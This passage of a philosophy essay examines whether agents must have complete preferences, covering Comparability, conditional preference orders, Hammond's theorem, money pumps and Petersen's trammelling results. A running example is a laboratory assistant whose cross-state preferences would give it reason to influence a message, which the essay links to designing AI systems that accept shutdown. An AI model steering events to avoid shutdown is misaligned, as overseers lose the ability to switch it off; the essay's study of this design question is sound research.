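Suppose instead that the write-up were identical in both weeks and the assistant could do it after either message, so that it appeared on both menus. If the assistant preferred the write-up to b after E, and preferred c to the write-up during the long week, transitivity would require it to prefer c to b. So transitivity can require an agent to compare options across belief states even without completeness, but only when an option appears on both menus.

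### Must an agent fill its gaps?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgments an agent holds, and doesn't require it to hold any in particular. We treat beliefs in much the same way. Someone with no opinion about how many fish are in a lake isn't inconsistent.

An agent has a practical reason to rank every pair of options on a menu, because the other options may drop out and leave only those two. That can't happen with a and c, which are never on a menu together. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the core requirements of decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. The assistant may want this stability, but it can have it without comparing the two jobs if it writes up after every E and starts the experiment after every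 other message.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield also argue that completeness is impossible for finite agents, because an action can have infinitely many possible outcomes and a finite agent can't hold coherent preferences over all of them. I find this less persuasive than it sounds.

An agent might have a rule that ranks any two outcomes on demand, just as a pocket calculator can add two numbers without storing every sum. But such a rule needs a common scale for a and c, and the assistant may not have one.

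Jeffrey's weaker requirement, coherent extendibility, is only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences consistently. Maurice fails this test if "home" is a single option, because he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, and no transitive ranking can contain all three preferences.

The assistant passes easily. It prefers a to b and c to d, and any of these six rankings preserves both preferences:

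- a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d
- a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b
- c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b
- c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b

Six more rankings contain one tie, and one contains two (a with c, and b with d), which gives the thirteen mentioned earlier. If we use utilities, there are infinitely many extensions. For example, a, b, c and d could be worth 10, 4, 8 and 3. Adding 5 to both c and d makes them worth 13 and 8, which puts c above a and d above b. Subtracting 5 instead makes them worth 3 and −2, which puts both below b. In both cases, the assistant still prefers a to b and c to d. The extensions disagree only about the four cross-belief pairs, which matter if the assistant can influence the message.

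### The argument that everyone's preferences are complete

Dorr and colleagues reject the idea that there are gaps to fill. They argue that all agents, including irrational ones, necessarily have complete preferences. Their argument begins with the logic of comparative words such as "taller" and "more useful". They defend a principle called Comparability: if x is at least as F as itself, and y is at least as F as itself, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. (The self-comparisons exclude things to which F doesn't apply at all.)

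Dorr and colleagues think Comparability best explains why we accept certain inferences that seem impeccable. For example, if Sue's invention is useful and Lou's isn't, then Sue's is more useful than Lou's. Similarly, if Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, then Parmesan is better.

They then say that to prefer x to y is to like x more than y, and to be indifferent is to like them equally. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes the vanilla more than the chocolate but doesn't prefer it. In Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish, the natural way to say that you prefer tea to coffee uses an explicit comparative, as in "I like tea more than coffee".

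The same reasoning applies to the assistant. It prefers a to b and c to d, so it likes a more than something and c more than something. It therefore likes both a and c to some degree, and by Comparability it likes a more than c, likes c more than a, or likes them equally. The argument does not require that anyone could offer it a and c together.

Dorr and colleagues also give a version of their argument for people who define preference by behaviour. They argue that "disposed" is a comparative word, so an agent presented with both x and y must be more disposed to choose x than y, less disposed, or equally disposed. This version is much weaker for a and c, because it assumes that the assistant is disposed to some degree to choose a "when presented with a choice between" a and c, and no such choice exists.

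One surprising consequence of the argument is that nobody could have cyclic preferences, however confused they were, because "likes more" is transitive. If Maurice didn't distinguish his two ways of staying at home, his preferences would be impossible rather than irrational. By similar reasoning about the word "confident", Dorr and colleagues conclude that everyone has an exact numerical degree of belief in every proposition in which they have any confidence. They also conclude that there is almost always a unique thing that we ought to do, want or believe.

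### How much the argument establishes

Most philosophers would rather give up Comparability than accept all this. Bales and colleagues describe a preferential gap that remains when one option is slightly improved. Someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche has no preference, even after remembering that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims.

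Dorr and colleagues reply that we don't always know our own preferences. Someone who can't decide between two cuisines for dinner may well prefer one of them without being able to tell which. They also argue that rejecting Comparability wouldn't remove the ban on cyclic preferences, since the ban follows from the much less controversial claim that "likes more" is transitive. Critics who want to allow both incomparable options and cyclic preferences would do better to deny that preferring is liking more.

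The judgment account does deny this, but that makes it somewhat less plausible, because a person can sensibly say "I prefer vanilla, though I'm not sure it's better", and can prefer an option that is probably slightly worse because it might be much better. Dorr and colleagues list Broome as a defender of the judgment account, but he seems less committed to it than that suggests. In *Publications to 5 July 2023*, Broome (2023) says his paper on reasoning with preferences identifies a core notion of preference as "a sort of comparative desire", which is close to liking more.

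A more promising reply accepts the argument about language and points out that comparative words are vague. Dorr and colleagues rely on vagueness when they say that many supposed counterexamples show only that x isn't *definitely* at least as F as y. Broome likewise argues that the vagueness of "better" explains why, in some cases, neither of two things seems better and they don't seem equally good. If "likes more" is vague too, it can be true that the assistant likes a more than c, likes c more than a, or likes them equally, without any one of these being definitely true. Each way of making the phrase precise would select one of the thirteen rankings, and nothing about the assistant has to favour one over the rest. Its preferences would be complete in the sense Dorr and colleagues defend, but a small improvement to a might still not produce a definite preference, which in practice is very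 close to having a gap.

Alternatively, the assistant might have a definite preference between a and c without knowing it. Hidden preferences about dinner are believable because they tend to show up in what people order and how much they enjoy it. A hidden preference between a and c might never show up in anything the assistant does, and it is hard to see what would make that preference favor one over the other.

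Dorr and colleagues allow that their principles need not hold for new technical terms. An engineer can therefore define "preference" by how a system responds to sweetening and build a system that lacks some preferences in that sense, even if in plain English it must like one option more or like both equally.

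## Is it enough to rank options within each belief state?

An engineer could build the laboratory assistant without any cross-belief comparisons. After message E, it would rank the write-up (a) above tidying its data (b). After the other message, it would rank the experiment (c) above calibrating the instruments (d). It would have no other preferences. Several theories of choice require only local rankings like these. These rankings are enough when the assistant's choices after one message have no connection with its choices after the other, but they can fail to settle an earlier decision that affects both.

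### Preferences that wait for information

Drapeau and Jamneshan (2018), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, begin with a person who has to say now whether she would rather go for a walk or visit a museum on a Sunday a month away. She prefers the walk if it is sunny and the museum if it isn't. Because she doesn't yet know the weather, she has no preference between them, but she will have one when she finds out.

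Their theory replaces completeness with three conditions. Under consistency, if an agent weakly prefers x to y given some event, she also does so given any narrower event. Under stability, if she weakly prefers x to y given each of two events, she also does so given that at least one of them occurs. Local completeness requires only that, for any two acts, she can rank them given some event. That event can be very specific. In one example, it is a sunny day with humidity between 15 and 20% and wind below 10 km/h.

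Drapeau and Jamneshan prove that local completeness, though it sounds weak, lets the agent rank every pair once it has enough information. For any x and y, the possibilities divide into an event in which x is better, an event in which y is better, and an event in which they are tied. Suppose instead that some possibilities are left over after we take the largest event of each kind. We can build a new act that matches y in the leftover part and x everywhere else. By local completeness, either x or the new act is better given some event. That event must lie in the leftover part, because the two acts are identical elsewhere. The agent can therefore rank x and y given that event, which contradicts its being left over.

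The walker can also adopt a plan, a rule fixed in advance for what to do after each thing she might learn. "Walk if sunny, museum otherwise" is her best plan, and the reverse is her worst. Walking whatever the weather and visiting the museum whatever the weather come in between, and she doesn't rank them against each other. The assistant's four plans form the same pattern. Its best plan is "a, c", meaning a after E and c otherwise, and its worst is "b, d". The plans "a, d" and "b, c" come in between, and the local rankings don't order them.

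Drapeau and Jamneshan never compare a with c, because they only compare acts given the same event. Luce and Krantz, by contrast, compare acts given different events. Other theories give the agent a separate complete ranking for every event. Drapeau and Jamneshan calculate that an agent facing five yes-or-no branchings in a row would need 4,294,967,296 of these rankings. They use a single incomplete ranking instead.

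Their theory suits preference gaps that come from missing information, but not Thornley's choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album if no information about the world would settle it. An agent with that gap violates local completeness. The theory therefore leaves out comparisons across belief states while still requiring the agent to rank everything in its best-informed belief states.

### One ranking for each belief

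In *Decision Problems*, Perea (2025) works mainly with a conditional preference relation, which ranks the agent's choices under every probabilistic belief about the states. Drapeau and Jamneshan's events are things the agent might learn for certain, whereas Perea's beliefs can hold any degree of confidence. The chapter is from a game theory textbook, where this approach is natural because a player's best strategy depends on what the player expects others to do. The player needs to rank strategies under each expectation, but not to compare one strategy under one expectation with another strategy under a different one.

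Problems can arise when a theory combines these rankings. Bayesian game theory assumes that every player obeys Savage's axioms and that this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, Mariotti (1995) shows that some basic principles of game theory conflict with Savage's ordering and dominance axioms, which are among the less disputed of his axioms. Mariotti attributes this to a deeper conflict between strategic reasoning and Savage's framework of states and acts.

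An observer can learn which of two acts a walker prefers by offering only those two, since removing the other options doesn't change the weather. Discovering a player's preferences this way is harder because removing a player's options can change what the other players expect, and so change their strategies, as Hammond explains in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*.

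A variant of rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. The opponent scores only by correctly guessing the player's move. The player scores 2 for a move that beats the guess, 1 for a move that matches it and 0 for a move that loses to it. If the rules allow the player only rock and paper, the opponent has no reason to guess scissors. Paper does better than rock against either remaining guess, so the player chooses paper. By the same reasoning, the player chooses scissors when only paper and scissors are allowed, and rock when only rock and scissors are allowed.

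Each of these choices is sensible, but together they form a cycle. They don't fit into one ranking because the player makes each with a different belief about the opponent. If we hold the belief fixed, the cycle disappears. A player who is certain the opponent will guess rock ranks paper first, rock second and scissors third.

Pierpaolo Battigalli replied to Mariotti by adding an exact copy of the player to the game, a device Hammond adopts. The copy only bets on what the opponents will do and can't affect their results. An observer can therefore offer it any pair of bets without giving the opponents a reason to react. The copy's choices reveal the probabilities it assigns to the opponents' strategies. Since the copy has the same beliefs and tastes as the player, those probabilities are also the player's. Hammond adds that they must be positive for every strategy the opponents might rationally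 use.

Battigalli's device keeps the player's beliefs about the opponents fixed while the menu changes, so it supports a complete ranking within one game but not a ranking of strategies from different games. *Subjective expected utility in games* (2008) extends Savage's approach in another way, replacing game theory's usual hierarchies of beliefs with hierarchies of preferences. Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, doubts that Savage's axioms can justify Bayesian game theory and holds that other foundations are at least as convincing.

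### What the local rankings leave open

Suppose the assistant ranks lotteries by expected utility after each message. Let u₁ be its utility function after E and u₂ its utility function after the other message. Each function has an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales do. Drapeau and Jamneshan prove a conditional version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which both the zero and the unit can differ between events.

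To value a plan, the assistant has to put the two scales together. If E has probability p, a plan that does x after E and y otherwise is worth

V(x, y) = p·u₁(x) + (1 − p)·(k·u₂(y) + m).

The positive number k converts units of u₂ into units of u₁, and m adjusts for their different zero points. The rankings within each belief state don't determine k or m.

Let a and c each be worth 1 on their own scales, let b and d each be worth 0, and let p be 0.5. The plans then have these values:

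| Plan (after E, otherwise) | Value | k = 0.5, m = 0 | k = 2, m = 0 | k = 2, m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.5 + 0.5(k + m) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a, d | 0.5 + 0.5m | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| b, c | 0.5(k + m) | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| b, d | 0.5m | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

If the assistant can choose freely after each message, "a, c" is the best plan whatever k and m are. It beats "a, d" because k is positive, and it beats "b, c" by 0.5. The assistant doesn't need to plan in advance, because it will carry out this plan by following its local ranking when the message arrives.

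Now suppose that the assistant has room in memory for only one program and has to load it before the message arrives. The writing program lets it do a after E but leaves only d after the other message. The program that runs the experiment lets it do c after the other message but leaves only b after E. The assistant has to choose between "a, d" and "b, c", whose values differ by

V(a, d) − V(b, c) = 0.5(1 − k).

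The assistant should load the writing program if k is below 1 and the experiment's program if k is above 1. The number m doesn't affect this choice, because the assistant gets the long week with the same probability whichever program it loads.

Here k is the assistant's gain from doing c instead of d, relative to its gain from doing a instead of b. It compares gains across belief states, rather than comparing a with c directly. In the last column of the table, a is worth 1 and c is worth only k + m = −1, so the assistant ranks a above c. It should still load the experiment's program, because running the experiment improves a bad week by 2, while writing up improves the last evening by only 1. Bradley's conditional prospects work similarly, since the value of "if E, then a" depends on how much a improves on E.

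If nothing settles k, the assistant has a gap between "a, d" and "b, c". Raising a from 1 to 1.1 doesn't close it, because k may still be more than 1.1. If every positive k is admissible, no improvement to a alone, however large, will close the gap. An assistant given only the two local rankings therefore has no basis for choosing which program to load, even when one would help far more by any human standard.

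If the assistant also ranks the two plans at other values of p, as an agent with one of Perea's conditional preference relations would, those rankings determine k. The plans "a, d" and "b, c" are equally good when p = (1 − p)k, so if the assistant is indifferent between them at p = 0.75, then k is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Rankings for every belief therefore contain more information than rankings for only the two belief states in which the assistant is certain. They still don't determine m, because it adds the same amount to both plans at any given p.

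The value of m matters when the assistant can change p. Suppose it will do a after E and c otherwise, and can raise the probability of E from 0.5 to 0.6. This changes the plan's value by

0.1(1 − k − m).

The value of c on a's scale is k + m, so the assistant gains by making E more likely if it ranks a above c, and loses if it ranks c above a. With k equal to 1, it loses 0.05 if m is 0.5 and gains 0.05 if m is −0.5. An assistant with no preference between a and c would not have this reason to influence the message, so the comparison matters to people designing systems that accept shutdown.

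An earlier decision can thus require the agent to compare options that it will never choose between later. When the assistant loads a program, it must weigh an improvement after one message against an improvement after the other, so it needs k. If it can influence the message, it must also weigh one whole situation against the other, so it needs m as well.

### Hammond's argument from consistent behaviour

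In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond published a theorem that seems to leave no room for such gaps. It derives complete rankings from an agent's behavior in decision trees. Hammond's paper opens by calling it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences (quoted in Levi, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, 2012).

A decision tree branches wherever the agent chooses, wherever a lottery with known probabilities is drawn, and wherever the agent learns something about the state of the world. Each path through the tree ends in a consequence. The agent has a behaviour rule that picks out one or more acceptable options at every point of choice. Hammond's later review of the theorem gives three premises:

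- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent treats the rest of a tree as it would treat the same choices if they stood alone, however it got there.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every finite tree with consequences from a given set, provided that all the known probabilities are positive. (Allowing zero would force the agent to be indifferent between all lotteries.)

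Hammond uses these premises to derive a complete and transitive ranking for every event. The rankings also satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If acceptable behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities, each ranking has an expected utility representation. Two further assumptions yield subjective probabilities that are all positive.

Maurice's circular choices show how transitivity follows. If he is offered home, Rome and mountaineering together, he must find at least one acceptable. Suppose it is Rome. Now suppose he first chooses between taking mountaineering and going on to a second choice, between home and Rome. The same three options are achievable, so consequentialism requires that Rome still be an acceptable result. But he can reach Rome only through the second choice, where he picks home. A similar decision tree leads to the same contradiction if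 he finds home or mountaineering acceptable instead.

The argument for completeness is much shorter. Hammond (2022) restates the theory in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* and defines weak preference so that an agent weakly prefers x to y if x is acceptable when only x and y are available. Under the rule, at least one available option is always acceptable, so the agent must weakly prefer one of the two to the other. Hammond quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that "abstention from a decision cannot exist", and adds that counting abstention as an option makes this true by definition.

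This definition records a gap as indifference if the agent finds both options acceptable. However, the theorem's other premises rule out some of the behaviour that gaps can produce. Thornley's ice cream customer, for example, doesn't rank pistachio against plain mint or mint with chocolate chips. Offered all three, the customer might accept pistachio or mint with chips, but reject plain mint because they prefer mint with chips.

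Suppose the customer can instead take mint with chips at one counter or go on to a second counter that has only pistachio and plain mint. The customer can still get any of the same three ice creams, so pistachio must still be an acceptable result, and so going on must be acceptable. At the second counter, dynamic consistency requires the customer to treat the choice as new, and in a new choice between those two, plain mint is also acceptable. The customer can therefore end up with plain mint, which consequentialism forbids.

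The customer can avoid this by remembering the first counter and refusing plain mint at the second. That seems sensible, but it violates dynamic consistency, because the customer's behaviour at the second counter depends on what was available earlier. So the argument against gaps relies on dynamic consistency, which one can reject without accepting a worse result. Money pumps raise the same issue.

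### Does the theorem compare a with c?

Hammond's agent has one ranking for each event, which orders only prospects given that event. No ranking compares a prospect given E with one given the other message, because in Hammond's trees the relevant event changes only with new information about the world, never at a point of choice.

The 1988 version nevertheless compares a with c in another way. Like Savage, Hammond used one set of consequences for every state. If both a and c belong to that set, the unrestricted domain includes a tree in which the assistant has just received E and must choose, on its last evening, between writing up and running a week-long experiment. This tree is impossible, like some of the acts in Savage's theory, but the ranking given E still has to order a and c.

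Hammond (2022) lets each state have its own set of consequences instead of a common one, partly to deal with decisions about fatal accidents. The assistant then never has to choose between a and c after E. It still has to rank "a, d" against "b, c", because the domain includes a tree in which it chooses between these plans before the message arrives.

The theorem for this version closely matches the derivation with k and m. Hammond assumes continuity and at least three differently ranked consequences in each state, and shows that a function v(s, y) then gives the value of consequence y in state s, with probability already included. We can multiply all the values by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each state without changing any ranking. So the rankings determine how improvements in one state trade off against improvements in another, but not the constants. In the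 assistant's case, they determine (1 − p)k/p, which is enough to decide which program to load, but they do not determine m.

To separate probability from utility, Hammond has to assume what he calls generalised state independence. This requires a single ranking of lotteries over the consequences from all the states, and the ranking given each state must agree with it. The single ranking compares a with c, but Hammond doesn't derive it from behaviour in trees.

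When the two messages have no consequences in common, almost any way of joining the two scales satisfies the assumption, so the assumption doesn't determine which way is right. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between "a, d" and "b, c". One universal ranking makes the step from d to c as large as the step from b to a, so the assistant must give E a probability of 0.5. Another makes the step from d to c three times as large, so the assistant must give E a probability of 0.75. Both rankings fit everything the assistant would do in every tree.

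The result also depends on how we model the message. In Hammond's trees, a lottery with known probabilities doesn't change the event. If the staff decide the message by tossing a fair coin, and we treat the toss as such a lottery, a and c become consequences in the same state. The unrestricted domain then includes a tree that offers a choice between them. If we treat the message as an unknown fact about the world, the assistant never faces that tree. It would be strange if the assistant's duty to compare a with c depended on which description its designers used.

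The case for the unrestricted domain is that a theory of rational choice should cover any problem an agent might face. That demand is reasonable for trees the agent could meet, such as the one with the two programs, but much less reasonable for a menu that contains both a and c. Drapeau and Jamneshan quote Aumann's objection to decisions about "highly hypothetical situations, which he will never face in real life". A choice between a and c is even more hypothetical, since the assistant couldn't face it in any circumstances.

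Hammond makes modest claims for the theorem. He writes in the earlier paper that the domain need only be "rich enough", and that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He intends them to make critics explain how an agent should choose in a sequence of decisions as well as in a single one. A designer who wants an assistant with gaps in its preferences should give that explanation.

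### Behaving as if one had a ranking

When Grilo (2026) presented the theorem to an online forum in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni raised a different objection. He argued that Hammond's result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness, and leaves open whether the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. Grilo agreed, quoting the AI model Claude's explanation that an agent that found two options incomparable and picked arbitrarily would look exactly like one that found them equally good.

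The explanation is right about a single choice, but not about a series of them. The ice cream customer picks arbitrarily between pistachio and each kind of mint, and a sweetening test shows that the customer isn't indifferent. To satisfy Hammond's premises, an agent with gaps in its preferences would have to make its arbitrary picks fit some complete ranking.

The assistant could do this without making any new judgments. For example, its designers could have it set k to 1 whenever it must choose which program to load. If it followed this rule in every tree, its behaviour would fit a complete ranking of plans, although it had never judged that the experiment improves the long week as much as the write-up improves the last evening. DiGiovanni's objection therefore succeeds if preferences are judgments. If they are dispositions to choose, the rule gives the assistant a preference between "a,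 d" and "b, c", but still none between a and c, because it leaves m open.

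## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be led into a sure loss?

If its designers set k to 1, the laboratory assistant will always resolve the gaps in its preferences the same way. An agent without such a rule may choose one way now and the other way later. Someone could try to profit from the difference with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent's preferences allow at each step but that leaves the agent with something worse than it had.

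The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. If Maurice didn't distinguish his two ways of staying at home, a travel agent could charge him a small fee to swap home for mountaineering, another to swap mountaineering for Rome, and another to swap Rome for home. He would end up back at home with less money. It is less clear that a similar scheme works against an agent that merely has gaps in its preferences.

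### How the pump works

We can add small sums of money to Thornley's choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. A is the egg with two dollars, A⁻ is the egg with one, and A⁻⁻ is the egg alone. B is the album with one dollar, and B⁻ is the album alone. With either item, the agent prefers more dollars to fewer, but it has a preference gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album.

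The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump in 1997. The agent starts with A (the egg and two dollars), and a trader offers B in exchange. If the agent accepts, the trader offers A⁻ (the egg and one dollar) in exchange for B. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and end up with a dollar less than if it had kept A. The agent must know about both offers from the start, since otherwise it might lose the dollar only because the trader knew more than it did.

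This pump permits the loss but doesn't force it. The agent could instead keep the album, and then the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a pump forcing only if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and tries to build a forcing pump against agents with gaps in their preferences.

Gustafsson first argues that the agent should refuse to give up A. Anyone who knowingly ends up with A⁻ when they could have kept A has acted irrationally, so at least one of the two trades must be irrational. Trading B for A⁻ isn't, because A is no longer available by then and the agent has no preference between B and A⁻. So the mistake must be giving up A. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, giving up A is a mistake even if the agent would then have kept B. In general, an agent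 that can have X shouldn't give it up for a choice between Y and a worse version of X unless it prefers Y to that worse version.

This precaution defeats Chang's pump, but a longer pump exploits it. The agent again starts with A and receives up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ (egg, one dollar) | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ (egg alone) | goes on to offer 3 |
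| 3 | B (album, one dollar) | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ (album alone) | keeps A (egg, two dollars) |

The agent works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it has a gap between A and B⁻, so it might take either. At offer 3 it can have B for certain, while refusing might leave it with B⁻, so the precaution requires it to accept. That makes offer 2 a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. It has a gap between those too, so it might accept. At offer 1, refusing might therefore leave it with A⁻⁻, so the precaution requires it to accept A⁻. It loses a dollar, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of such offers.

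The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that gaps are symmetrical, so if the egg can be made somewhat worse without giving the agent a preference between it and the album, the album can too. Another is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force the agent to be irrational in any possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson defends this second assumption by arguing that being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck.

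The most disputed assumption is decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson relies on it to argue that trading B for A⁻ is not irrational. It plays much the same role here as dynamic consistency does in Hammond's theorem.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley rejects separability in *There are no coherence theorems* and proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent in Chang's pump that has given up A for B refuses A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than A.

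The rule also prevents the loss from the four offers. An agent that reached offer 4 would already have turned down B, so it would refuse B⁻ and keep A. At offer 3 it could therefore take B or go on to keep A. At offer 2 it would refuse A⁻⁻, having turned down A⁻. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so the caution that led the agent into the loss now favours refusing.

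Thornley proves that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because X ≻ Y. Following it goes against the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

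Gustafsson would object that once the agent has given up A, A is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence its next choice. But sunk costs are a bad guide because they lead people to do things they would otherwise prefer not to do, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. An agent with a preference gap between B and A⁻ doesn't give up anything it prefers by using its memory of A to choose between them. *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents* also identifies separability as the critical assumption.

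Separability is even easier to reject when the question is how AI systems will behave. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, but someone predicting that advanced AI systems will have them must assume that these systems will in fact ignore past options. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, since remembering past options lets the systems avoid money pumps without giving up anything they care about.

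### Does the rule fill the gaps?

Critics replied that the rule gradually closes the agent's preference gaps, as the pump was supposed to do. Once an agent has given up A for B, it will refuse A⁻ from then on, just as if it preferred B to A⁻. If enough gaps close in this way, it will behave like an agent with complete preferences.

Thornley accepts that this can happen, but only after the agent has turned down a wide range of options. Its behaviour becomes complete once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something better than one of the two. Turning down A closes the gaps between B and A⁻ and between B and A⁻⁻, but not the gap between B and A. If A and B are the best egg and the best album anyone could offer, the agent can never turn down anything better than either, so that gap never closes.

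An observer could still detect a preference gap with a sweetening test. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, later accepts B in exchange for A, and then refuses to trade B for A plus three dollars. The choice and the exchange indicate that it strictly prefers neither A nor B, and the refusal rules out indifference.

### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results about agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable. Chang's pump is a problem only for opportunism, because the agent's preferences don't compel it to accept either trade.

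The theorems require only that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict one, a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences can meet this condition without being transitive. They meet it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves them all, so it amounts to the coherent extendibility that Jeffrey asked for.

Petersen builds on Bradley's strong maximality rule. Under this rule, the agent discards every option it ranks below another, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing. Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was worse than an alternative it had earlier. In Chang's pump, B and A⁻ are both acceptable at the second trade, but A was better than A⁻, so the agent keeps B.

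What the rules guarantee depends on how the agent plans.

| How the agent plans | What Petersen shows |
|---|---|
| Myopic: it treats each choice as if it were the only one | Strong maximality makes it unexploitable if there is no uncertainty |
| Naive: it picks the plan it likes best now and reconsiders at each step | The dynamic rule makes it opportunistic, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
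| Sophisticated: it predicts its later choices and works backwards | The dynamic rule makes it opportunistic even if probabilities do depend on its later plans |
| Resolute: it adopts a plan and sticks to it | It never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start |

The tie-breaker is necessary for some of these results. Petersen shows that a sophisticated agent using only strong maximality can still pass up a sure gain. All the theorems assume precise probabilities.

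Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the drift towards acting as if one's preferences were complete, which occurs when repeated choice shrinks the set of options that the agent may pick. Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows in advance which choices it might face. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but this shows only that it has picked a plan, and it could have picked the other one.

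Unexpected choices can cause some trammelling. If the agent gives up A for B, believing the trading is over, and the trader then offers A⁻, the agent has to keep B despite the gap between B and A⁻. But Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if the unexpected choices contain no new options, and puts a limit on it if they do. The limit applies when the options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class stays open however many choices the agent faces, so there are always at least as many open options as classes.

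This limit assumes that there are no chance events and that comparability is transitive. The ice cream customer violates the second assumption, because the customer can compare pistachio to mint with raisins, and presumably mint with raisins to plain mint, but not pistachio to plain mint. The laboratory assistant satisfies it, since a and b form one class of comparable options and c and d form the other.

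In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that picking B from A, A⁺ and B doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A⁺, because it might pick A⁺ if it faced the same choice again.

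Wentworth is right about what the agent will do for the rest of any one run, though Petersen is right about what it might do if we could start it many times from the same point. What it does for the rest of a single run seems to matter more to anyone hoping to switch it off.

### A contract over pizza

An agent could be safe from every sure loss and still do better on average without its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it usually would, reversing a view Wentworth published four years earlier. They represent an agent with gaps as a committee whose members must all agree to a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

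| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the agent in Chang's pump has a gap between B and both A and A⁻.

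Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John and David each give up one veto before they know which trades they will be offered. Suppose they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. Without the contract they refuse both offers, so David expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and John expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With the contract they accept both, so David expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 and John expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

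If the offers are less evenly balanced, the contract may have to be random. Suppose the chance of starting with mushroom is only 0.2. David expects 2.6 without the contract but only 2.2 with it, because he gives up anchovy so often. He does better if he waives his veto with probability 0.25 and John always waives his. The chance of ending with anchovy then stays at 0.8, and the 0.2 chance of mushroom becomes a 0.2 chance of pepperoni. Compared with having no contract, David's expectation rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

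Under this contract, the pair act as if they were maximising a single utility function, such as twice David's utility plus John's. Mushroom is then worth 4, while anchovy and pepperoni are worth 7 each, so the pair can randomise between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and both of them. An agent with such gaps therefore has a reason to commit to more complete preferences, and only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable.

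The argument has limits, some of which its authors list. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no contract that suits them both. A commenter added that, for the argument to work, the trades must be reversible and come up more than once. It is also hard to see what contract could help when the trade is one man's life for the other's, since neither would give up his own.

### Is the contract necessary?

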